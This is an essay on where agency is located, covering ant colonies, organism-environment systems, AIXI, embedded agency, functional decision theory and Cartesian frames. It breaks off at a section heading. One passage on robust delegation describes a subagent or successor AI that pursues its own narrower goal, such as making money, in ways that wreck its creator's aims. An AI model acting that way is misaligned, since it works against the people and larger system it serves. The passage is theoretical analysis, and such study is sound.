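# Locating agency across organisms and environments

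## What it means to locate agency, and why the organism is the usual answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins by defining an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers of action have mostly had people in mind, who act on intentions. Biologists and theorists of agency often use the word more widely, for any system that is distinguishable from its surroundings, is a source of its own actions, and steers outcomes towards a goal. Agency in this wider sense may come in degrees. Locating agency means saying which part of the world has it, and so drawing a boundary between the agent and its environment. For a cat or a bacterium, the usual answer is the organism, meaning everything inside the skin or the membrane. Some writers have instead proposed groups of organisms, loops that run through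 an organism and the things around it, or patterns that many separate bodies carry.

Rock ants show why locating agency in the organism needs a defence. When something destroys a colony's nest, scouts search for a new cavity and the colony moves. In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) offered colonies a good nest and a poor one, with a radio tag on every worker and an automatic door on each nest. Once an ant had entered one nest, the door of the other stayed shut to her until the colony had nearly decided. No ant could compare the two, yet the colonies chose as quickly as when every ant could visit both, and no less accurately. A scout may need only to accept or reject a nest by her own fixed standard, as Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) had already argued from a model in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is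 Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*.

So the colony ended up in the better nest, though no ant had compared it with the worse one. Robinson and colleagues describe the colony as "a cognitive entity". A sceptic will answer that there were only ants following rules, and that "the colony chose" is shorthand for what they did. Settling this disagreement requires some account of what an agent is.

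### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description they hope nobody will dispute. They say agency involves a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. They derive three conditions from this description.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, someone else would have to draw the observer's boundary, and so on without end. This regress is a real problem, but it seems to show only that not every agent can have its boundary drawn by someone else. One observer who individuates herself is enough to stop the regress, and she could then draw the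 boundaries of as many robots or colonies as she liked.

The system must also be the source of what it does, which they call interactional asymmetry. They consider two ways of making this precise and find both wanting. Perhaps the agent is the side that supplies the energy. But a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work, and it is still flying somewhere. Perhaps the agent is the side whose changes come first and predict changes on the other side. But someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives off it go through almost the same descent, and only a split second at the top separates the accident from the action. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a notion weaker than causation, which they call modulation:

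dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third is asymmetric because the agent's own state temporarily changes some of the conditions. The diver, for example, uses muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then produces the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that this part of their account is incomplete, and one difficulty they raise is what should count as modulating a parameter. Whoever writes the equations has to decide that, so the account again depends on an observer.

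Finally, the system must act by norms of its own. A norm is a condition that a process ought to meet but can fail to meet, such as a bacterium's reaching food. The law of gravity is not a norm in this sense, because planets cannot fail to follow it. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they are not subject to any norm. Barandiaran and colleagues trace the norms of living things to precariousness. An organism has to keep working to go on existing, which makes some conditions good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks.

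They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
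| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts concern particular interactions. A kitten can clearly act, but it is doubtful that being warm is something it does. Under the full definition, a system is an agent *for a particular coupling* with its environment. The system must be a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down on its own. Its environment consists of the processes outside the network that affect it and that it affects in turn, and the network needs certain conditions there to continue. The system must also alter its coupling with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

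The bacterium is the model case, but the definition does not mention cells. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes to be chemical reactions, organs, large-scale patterns of brain activity or social habits. On their view, life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They also require that the modulation come from the system as a whole, not from a central controller, which is harder to apply to an animal with a brain than to an ant colony. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates the position and traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

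If the definition does not stop at the organism, the preference for organisms must have some other source.

### Two reasons for calling an organism an agent

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, looked for that source in his short 2023 paper "The Concept of Agent in Biology". He found two motives that writers on the subject tend to conflate. *Concepts of Agency in Biology*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, gives his names for them.

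The "organisms-as-agents thesis" holds that organisms really have some or all of the attributes of agency, and that this sets them apart from organs, tissues, species and ecosystems. The thesis rests on what organisms do here and now, so it would be true even of an organism built in a laboratory.

The "organism-as-agent heuristic" is to treat organisms as if they were agents, without claiming that they are, because doing so helps biologists understand how evolution shaped them. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of Okasha's earlier book on the subject discusses his example of a cactus. We can think of the plant as having the goal of surviving, and of its spines as a strategy against herbivores, without supposing that it wants anything.

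A writer's motive affects what "agent" should mean, and Okasha distinguishes four senses. A minimal agent does something rather than having something done to it, as when a rat moves its own paw instead of an experimenter moving it. An intelligent agent senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. A rational agent chooses consistently enough to be described as maximising something, and an intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires. The heuristic works with the rational or the intentional sense, since it borrows the way people explain one another's choices. The thesis fits the intelligent sense best, but cells and the immune system also respond flexibly and pursue goals. None of the four senses applies only to organisms. Okasha suspects that autonomy is what they lack, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues were trying to define.

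Biologists have questioned both motives. Gardner (2019), reviewing the same book, complains that Okasha focuses on whether the concept of an agent describes organisms well. Gardner argues that usefulness is what finally justifies a scientific concept, so the test is whether thinking about agents leads to testable hypotheses. By that standard, the heuristic could succeed even if the thesis were false. *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* criticizes the view that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms, calling it unsound and unsupported by current biology. This is a serious objection to the strongest version of the thesis, but it does not seem to affect a more modest version, on which organisms are agents and ordinary mechanisms explain how.

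The disagreement was still open in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that Okasha insists on distinguishing real agents from things that merely act as if they were agents. The same article quotes the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who doubts that agency is all-or-none.

A reader of the LessWrong summary, clem, who is a researcher in a group that studies the alignment of complex systems, raised the different worry that both of Okasha's motives concern only organisms. They don't address how agents at different levels interact, such as ants with their colonies or cancer cells with the bodies they grow in, which clem thought most interesting. particlemania replied that Okasha was addressing a debate about organisms, and that the focus was reasonable anyway because organisms have "some structural integrity", which can make the boundary between agent and environment well defined. particlemania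 added that collectives might need a discussion of their own.

The reply is fair about the paper's purpose and probably explains why people look to the organism first. An animal holds together, moves as one piece and has an obvious edge. But a pebble has structural integrity too, so an edge is not enough to make something an agent. The cancer case is harder for particlemania, because a tumour lies inside the skin, and the skin does not determine whether there is one agent inside it or several. clem remarks elsewhere that theories of agency, like most of theoretical biology, often simply assume an account of what makes something an individual.

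### Three claims that look alike

People who look for agency beyond the single organism may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One claim is that a group of organisms can itself be an agent, and a rock ant colony is a candidate. The ants are separate animals, so the case for the colony's agency depends on how they interact. If the scouts stopped recruiting one another, the colony would no longer choose anything, even though each ant would be as healthy as before.

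Another claim, which needs only a single organism, is that agency belongs to a loop through an organism and its environment. Järvilehto (1998), in *The Theory of the Organism-Environment System*, asserts that in any functional sense organism and environment "form only one unitary system". Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, defend an "active externalism" on which the environment helps to drive thinking. Their subject is the mind, so extending their view to agency takes a further argument. The individuality condition requires an agent to stand apart from something else, and if organism and environment always form one system, as Järvilehto holds, it is hard to see what that system could stand apart from. A defender of loops does better to say which parts of the surroundings belong to the agent. The test would be to remove the outside part, leave the organism intact, and see whether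 the steering fails.

The remaining claim is that one agent can be a pattern realised in many organisms. The way biologists count individuals offers a model for this. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Philosophy of Biology*, recounts Daniel Janzen's 1977 argument about dandelions. They produce seeds without sex, and the seedlings are genetic copies of the parent, so from an evolutionary point of view a dandelion is one scattered object with many small parts. Godfrey-Smith also gives the more familiar example of apple trees around the world that all derive from a single tree in Iowa and belong to the same clone. The parts of such an individual need not touch or exchange signals, and the whole survives the death of any one of them.

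Janzen's argument depends on the copies being identical. *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a "super-organism"* makes this point about aphids, which also reproduce by cloning, and examines it using molecular markers. Even perfect copies would not make an agent, though. Janzen was counting individuals for evolutionary purposes, and the apple trees' shared genome doesn't show that the scattered whole does anything or steers towards anything. Anyone who wants to call a pattern an agent has to show that separately.

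The three claims are independent, so a person can accept that colonies are agents and reject the other two. More than one can also apply to the same animals. In an ant species whose foragers lay scent trails, the colony chooses a food source using chemicals left on the ground, so the group claim and the loop claim might both be true.

### Nested and overlapping agents

If there are agents larger than an organism, some agents will have others as parts. The larger agent is called a superagent, and the agents within it are called subagents. The simplest arrangement is nesting, in which each agent sits wholly inside the next. Assuming for now that wards and hospitals are agents, a ward is nested in its hospital because everyone on the ward's staff is also on the hospital's staff.

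Suppose one of the ward's nurses sings in a choir. The ward and the choir are then overlapping agents, meaning they share a member but neither contains the other. With nested agents, we can at least list the levels from the inside out and ask at which level something happened, but the ward and the choir have no such order. If the nurse swaps a shift to get to a rehearsal, her act helps the choir and hinders the ward somewhat, and we can't decide which of them it belongs to by ranking levels.

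Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several scales of self-maintenance (metabolic, immune, neural and social) in nested hierarchies. They add, in a single sentence, that different autonomous organisations may also overlap in the material that makes them up. Overlap is a problem for anyone who hopes to find agents by dividing the world into separate pieces, because two overlapping agents cannot both be pieces of the same division.

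Anyone who proposes a method for locating agents must therefore say where the boundary is, what acts, and whose goal it is. These three questions correspond roughly to the three conditions of 2009, and they need separate answers. When a cat warms her kitten, the cat acts, but the norm her action satisfies is the kitten's. The answers may also depend on choices the observer made beforehand, such as which variables to measure. For the rock ants, the boundary might enclose one scout, the colony, or the colony and its nest. A scout accepts a cavity, and the colony moves. A good nest serves both the scout and the colony, so we cannot tell from the choice of nest alone whose goal the move was.

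## Agents that are part of the world they act on

Theorists of rational choice usually settle where the boundary is before they begin. They put the agent on one side and the environment on the other, and join the two with an output channel for actions and an input channel for observations. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has this form. At each step AIXI sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the formula for the action at step k:

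a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step. The final sum runs over every computer program q that responds to these actions with exactly these observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and each extra bit halves its weight, so simpler environments get more weight. In effect, AIXI considers every possible future, weights each one by the programs that produce it, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

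Events in the environment can change what AIXI observes but cannot damage or rewrite its formula. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. AIXI is even further outside than the player, because it considers only environments that a computer program could generate, and no program could compute AIXI's own choices. AIXI therefore cannot appear in any of the worlds it considers.

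### Moving the line when the agent is outside

Even in this model, someone has to decide where the channels run. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns to play video games from screen images. Programmers commonly shrink the images before the program learns from them. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as the agent's first processing step, and the program runs the same way under either description. But researchers analyse such learners using an optimal value function, which gives the most reward an agent can expect after a particular action in a particular state. Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes the states, and so generally changes this function.

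Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which are equally common. Only one action is available, and it pays 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If the environment merges A and B before the agent sees them, there is a single situation whose reward averages 0.5, and the prediction is correct. If the agent does the merging, there are two situations, and the prediction is off by 0.5 in each. A standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least

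v* − 2√(C(ε + e))

where v* is the best possible average reward, ε is the error that comes from limited data, e is the average squared error of the best available prediction, and C measures how well the data cover the available actions. In the example v* is 0.5, ε is 0 and C is 1. When the environment does the merging, e is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. When the agent does it, e is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to −0.5, which is worthless because no reward is below 0. The learner actually gets 0.5 on average either way.

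Jiang then proves a guarantee that refers to states only through the learner's own predictions, so it stays the same wherever we draw the boundary. The example therefore shows that an apparent property of the problem can partly be a property of its description, not that the boundary affects what a learner does. Both descriptions also assume that a boundary exists.

### What an agent loses by being inside

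Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of embedded agents, for which no line between agent and environment is given in advance. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat his game as a function that turns button presses into images. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy has no such function, because her actions are part of her world. Her head is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold all of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

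They divide Emmy's difficulties into four problems, which they regard as parts of a single one. Decision theory is the problem of what it means for her to choose. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not do A, then A has probability zero. The usual formula for the probability of a result B given A, P(A and B)/P(A), then becomes 0/0, so she cannot use it to work out what A would have led to.

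The problem of embedded world models arises because Emmy is smaller than the world she models. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. Many proofs that this works assume that the truth is on the list, but Emmy cannot store a complete description of a world that contains her and her list. She can still predict nearly as well as her best hypothesis, but her confidence may swing between hypotheses forever, and her conclusions about causes may be wrong. Her model can also change the thing she is modelling. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and deliberately build a different route.

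The problem of robust delegation arises because Emmy can improve herself or build a successor. She decides what the successor will be like, but it may be far more intelligent than she is, and she needs some reason to expect it to keep pursuing her goals. Subsystem alignment is the similar problem of keeping her own parts from working against her. If she wants to save the world and sets up a subagent that wants only to make money, the subagent may favour plans that make a great deal of money but wreck the world. Demski and Garrabrant discuss subagents mainly as a hazard to the larger agent, though a rock ant colony could not choose a nest without its scouts.

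### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get money. Demski and Garrabrant use this simple choice to show how much decision-making normally depends on the boundary between an agent and its environment. They write the agent and its universe as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe program pays 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent program spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent outputs 5 it gets x, and if it outputs 10 it gets y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

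If the agent searches long enough for such a proof, it always takes the five, even though we would expect it to find none and take the ten. The cause is the following sentence, P: "If the agent outputs 5 it gets 5, and if it outputs 10 it gets 0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and outputs 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
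3. The agent did not output 10. In logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if P has a proof, then P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it has the code of both programs.
5. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
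6. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

The proof is correct, even though the agent would have received ten dollars if it had taken the ten. The agent was reasoning with a logical "if", under which anything follows from an output that never happens.

The obvious repairs work only in part. If the agent looks for short proofs first and takes whichever action comes out better, it takes the ten, because the true sentence about the payoffs has a very short proof. But if somebody makes the universe program harder to predict, the misleading proof can become the shorter one. Making the agent uncertain does not help much either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still reason wrongly about the case where it does. Another repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at times it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This often succeeds,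 but an action can have different consequences as a rare experiment than as a habit. A security guard who steals once, at random, might get away with it, but an interviewer who judges character very well will not hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

One could object that this only shows that agents shouldn't make decisions by searching for proofs about themselves, since people take the ten without any trouble. Demski and Garrabrant agree that people manage, and they don't expect real machines to fail in this particular way, but they argue that nobody can yet say how people do it. When we look at the problem from outside, we can imagine putting a different agent into it and seeing what happens. To do that, we must already have cut the universe into an agent and a universe with a hole where the agent goes, which they describe as "most of the work". So a boundary marks where an agent stops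 and also determines what we mean by the same world with a different action in it.

### An agent that its environment computes

Seven years earlier, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) had tried to do without a separate agent. They begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and rewrite both, while a separate machine of unlimited power still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program it will actually have. Even with this partial embedding, no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives all the others full reward.

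They then let the environment run the code as well, so that the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides. They define the value of an agent as

V(π_<t) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_<t) [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

where π_t is the state of the agent at step t, π_<t is the series of its earlier states, and π_1:t is the series up to and including step t. The environment is ρ, which gives the probability of each next state. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γ_t is how much step t counts. The best agent is the initial program π_1, up to some maximum length, that has the highest value. Actions and observations no longer appear in the formula.

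Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a pattern called its "heart" survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them. The heart may also drift out of the original square. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between the agent and the environment "may quickly blur or disappear" once the two begin to interact. After that, π_t describes only the part of the grid that the utility function uses, which could be the whole grid. They leave open whether the initial program or the utility function determines the agent's identity.

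The heart looks rather like the precarious organisms of Barandiaran and colleagues, which have to keep working to exist. But its norm comes from u, which is picked by the person who sets up the problem and need not be represented anywhere in the agent. If u instead counted the live cells in the whole grid, the best square might destroy itself to produce more of them, and it would be hard to call that norm the square's own.

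Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring reintroduce an outside designer who surveys the universe and picks the best agent to place in it. The objection seems right, and Orseau and Ring partly concede it. They write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, and then add that the programmers are also part of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think that treating the agent as a mere collection of bits captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

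### Universal agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter prefer to change AIXI as little as possible. Their "joint AIXI" treats its own actions as data to explain, so a single hypothesis can cover both what the agent sees and what it does. They study it in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. They prove that joint AIXI fails to learn this rule for some sequences of actions, although a person would learn it easily. The failure requires a sequence that no program could generate, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one through its own choices. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment that a program could generate.

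In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents with hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself and any other agents. Such an agent predicts its own next action as well as its next observation, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple universes leads agents to make this connection, because a universe of similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than a universe of dissimilar ones.

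Agents that model each other also face a problem of circularity. Expanding one agent's hypotheses to include the other's strategy can change what the first agent does, and its new strategy may no longer be among the other's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents that use it, so the agents can predict one another consistently.

These approaches improve on AIXI, but they make the agent part of the world mainly in its own beliefs. The history it learns from is still sorted into actions and observations beforehand. Someone has to do that sorting, and a scout ant's history would look very different from her colony's.

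### The agent as a computation

Copies make it harder still to say where an embedded agent ends. Suppose two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant point out that each robot could think it controls only its own action or the actions of both, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. One proposal is that the agent is a computation that happens in both robots.

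In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work out how to choose on roughly this basis. They consider a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two cannot communicate.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

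In causal decision theory, an agent compares what her acts would cause. Nothing she does can affect her twin, so she gives some fixed probability p to the twin's cooperating. If she cooperates, she expects $1,000,000 × p. If she defects, she expects $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), or $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Her twin does the same calculation, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

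An agent using functional decision theory asks which output of her decision procedure would be best. Her twin runs the same procedure, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect, so both cooperate.

Evidential decision theorists, who choose the act that would be the best news, also cooperate here, and so do the agents of Meulemans and colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish their view, functional decision theory, from the evidential one with an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be bad news, but a functional agent smokes because the lesion is not computing her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048.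 If one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other.

The twins support the idea that an agent is a pattern in many bodies better than the dandelion and the apple trees did, because the twins' shared procedure determines what each twin does. If the agent is the procedure, agents can also overlap in unexpected places. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if she foresees that the agent will leave a smaller sum behind. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, so part of the agent might be in the predictor's head.

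But functional decision theory doesn't require us to say this. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are, and someone could follow their advice while believing that the twins are two agents who reason alike. Each twin also cooperates to get her own million. They share a decision but not a goal, unlike people engaged in team reasoning, who ask what "we" should do.

### Finding the agent by its source code

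*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) takes computations more literally. It first criticises agents like AIXI. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so an agent that wants to predict the images from its camera also needs a "bridge rule", which specifies where in the universe the camera is and how physical states turn into pixels. This rule may well be more complicated than the laws. "All the pixels go black" is also a very simple event to the agent, so it has to take seriously the idea that physics works differently afterwards, even if someone has only thrown a towel over the camera. Such an agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory like evolution for explaining how the agent came to exist.

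Kosoy and Appel replace the bridge rule with joint hypotheses about physical states and program outputs. An operation they call the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running under each hypothesis. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which. If, under the hypothesis, a lamp lights up exactly when the output is 1, the physical world carries information about the output, and the universe counts as running the program. If the lamp is off whatever the output, the universe need not be running the program. The agent can then locate itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's own source code.

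With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore take an infra-Bayesian approach, which represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions and doesn't specify how likely each distribution in a set is.

They also value computations instead of physical things, and the mathematics then requires that running more computations never makes things worse. A selfish agent of this kind could never prefer death to anything else, and creating an extra, disconnected world could never be bad on balance, however miserable its inhabitants were. Many people would reject both conclusions. About a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and had no solution that avoided "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

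### When two processes run the same computation

Anyone who identifies agents with computations has to say when two physical processes are running the same computation. An eight-digit calculator and a ten-digit calculator give the same result for 6288 + 1048 but different results when the sum has nine or ten digits, so whether they compute the same function depends on which sums we include. If a calculator displays every answer backwards, we could say that it computes something other than addition, or that it adds correctly but has an odd display. Without limits on how we interpret an object's states, almost any complicated object could count as running almost any program.

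The twins raise the same difficulty. They are in different rooms and see slightly different things, so their shared procedure has a different input in each room. We want to ignore details like the wallpaper and keep whatever affects the decision, but it is not obvious how to separate the two when the twins are less alike. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately set aside the question of how an agent identifies what depends on her procedure. They discuss a related worry, that imagining a fixed function with a different output means imagining a logical impossibility, and they admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to do this. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims, some of which must be impossible. That may explain how an agent could imagine a different output, but it does not help her decide which other processes share it.

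The other frameworks offer partial answers. Meulemans and colleagues treat two agents as similar to the extent that their programs can be compressed together, but we would still need to know how much an agent controls something that is only 90% like her. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that control should fall off sharply as the resemblance weakens, and then ask how that would work. Kosoy and Appel have an exact test for whether a universe is running a program, but it applies only to a hypothesis that already links programs to physical states. Kosoy describes finding the right prior over hypotheses as a big open problem.

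These ideas don't settle which boundary should replace the old one. We could use Orseau and Ring's formula to score a rock ant scout, a colony, or a colony together with its nest, but we would first have to choose one of these and decide what to value. A functional decision theorist might instead treat the choices of all scouts that accept nests by the same rule as one decision made in many bodies. The agent would then be the rule, which would still exist if the scouts never met, unlike the colony. To compare such divisions, we need to write down several of them for the same world, which Cartesian frames let us do.

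## Dividing one world into agent and environment with Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame is a table that gives the world resulting from each pairing of an agent's option with an environment's state. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, introduced these tables in a series of posts that began with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers. Garrabrant treats the line between agent and environment, which is fixed in AIXI, as one way of describing a world, so a single set of possible worlds can have many frames.

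Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·)

where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's states, and the dot is a function that takes an option a and a state e and returns a world a · e in W. A "world" can be a complete history of the universe or a rough description that leaves nearly everything out.

Suppose two ants have hold of the same load, and each pulls it left or right. If both pull left, the load goes left. If both pull right, it goes right, and otherwise it is stuck. W then has three worlds: Left, Stuck and Right. In ant 1's frame, ant 2 is part of the environment:

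| | Ant 2 pulls left | Ant 2 pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 pulls left | Left | Stuck |
| Ant 1 pulls right | Stuck | Right |

In the pair's frame, both ants are in the agent and nothing is left outside to vary, so the environment has only one state:

| | Only state |
|---|---|
| Both pull left | Left |
| Ant 1 pulls left, ant 2 right | Stuck |
| Ant 1 pulls right, ant 2 left | Stuck |
| Both pull right | Right |

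The two tables describe the same ants and the same load. They look like the tables decision theorists use, but their entries are worlds rather than payoffs, so neither table shows where the ants want the load to go.

### What each agent can bring about

AIXI has an output channel, whereas Garrabrant replaces outputs with the statements about the world that an agent can force to be true or false. Let T be any set of worlds in W.

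- The agent can *ensure* T if it has an option a such that a · e is in T for every state e. In the table, some row lies wholly inside T.
- The agent can *prevent* T if it has an option a such that a · e is outside T for every state e. Some row lies wholly outside T.
- The agent *controls* T if it can both ensure T and prevent T.

Ant 1 can ensure "Left or Stuck" by pulling left and "Stuck or Right" by pulling right. She can also trivially ensure the set of all three worlds. She can prevent Right by pulling left and Left by pulling right, and she can trivially prevent the empty set. She controls nothing, because she can't both ensure and prevent any set.

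The pair can ensure any of the three worlds, because each fills a whole row. It can also prevent any world by choosing a different one. It therefore controls all six sets of worlds other than the empty set and the set of all three. Ant 2's frame has the same form as ant 1's, so neither ant has any control alone, although the pair does.

This is a clear example of something people often say loosely about groups, but it depends on two choices we made when we wrote the tables. One is how finely we describe the worlds. Ant 1 surely controls which way she pulls, but our three worlds don't record it, so she controls nothing in the tables. If we use four worlds, one for each combination of pulls, she controls the set of worlds in which she pulls left. She still doesn't control whether the load goes left, but the pair does.

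The other choice was to leave nothing in the pair's environment. If a stone might be blocking the load, the pair's frame gets a second column in which every entry is Stuck. The pair can still ensure Stuck, by pulling in opposite directions, but it can no longer prevent it. Every row now contains Stuck, so any set the pair can ensure includes Stuck, and any set it can prevent excludes it. No set does both, so the pair controls nothing. The definition of control doesn't depend on how likely a state is, so a one-in-a-billion stone removes as much control as a common one. Garrabrant gets the same result for a person choosing whether to carry an umbrella when a meteor might have hit the earth before she was born. One remedy is to delete the unwanted column and describe what the agent controls assuming there is no meteor, or no stone.

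The pair's table also doesn't show whether the ants coordinate. Two ants that each pull at random have the same joint options as two that work together perfectly. The table shows what somebody could bring about by choosing both pulls, but we would need other evidence that anything in the pair chooses both.

### What each agent can observe

AIXI also has an input channel, which Garrabrant replaces with the idea of making one's choices depend on a fact. An agent can *observe* T if, for every two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that amounts to "a₀ if T, otherwise a₁". In symbols, for every state e,

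a · e = a₀ · e whenever a · e is in T, and

a · e = a₁ · e whenever a · e is not in T.

Any agent that has options can trivially observe the empty set and the whole of W. Ant 1 can observe nothing else, because her only options are to pull left and to pull right, whatever her partner does. Suppose that she can feel ant 2's pull before she chooses her own, as real ants carrying a load might. She gains two options:

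| | Ant 2 pulls left | Ant 2 pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | Left | Stuck |
| Always pull right | Stuck | Right |
| Pull the same way as ant 2 | Left | Right |
| Pull the opposite way | Stuck | Stuck |

Now she controls whether the load moves, though not which way it goes. By the definition, she still can't observe anything that matters. "Stuck" appears in both columns, so a stuck load doesn't show which way ant 2 pulled. If we instead use four worlds, one for each combination of pulls, she can observe which way ant 2 pulls. Garrabrant accepts that what an agent can observe depends on how finely we describe the world, as well as on the agent.

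We also can't give both ants these new options in a single table. If ant 1 decides to pull the same way as ant 2, and ant 2 decides to pull the opposite way to ant 1, no combination of pulls satisfies both. A frame has to give one world for every pair of choices, so one ant must go first.

A similar contradiction is behind Garrabrant's first theorem, which is that no agent can observe a set of worlds that it controls, as long as its environment has at least one state. Suppose the pair could observe Left. It would then need an option equivalent to "if the load goes left, don't send it left; otherwise, send it left". But if the load goes left under this option, the pair has sent it somewhere else, and if it doesn't, the pair has sent it left. So the pair has complete control over the load and can observe nothing about it. Garrabrant admits that this may seem counterintuitive, but "observe"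 here means having something settled that one's choice can depend on, and nothing about the load is settled until the pair has chosen.

### When one agent is part of another

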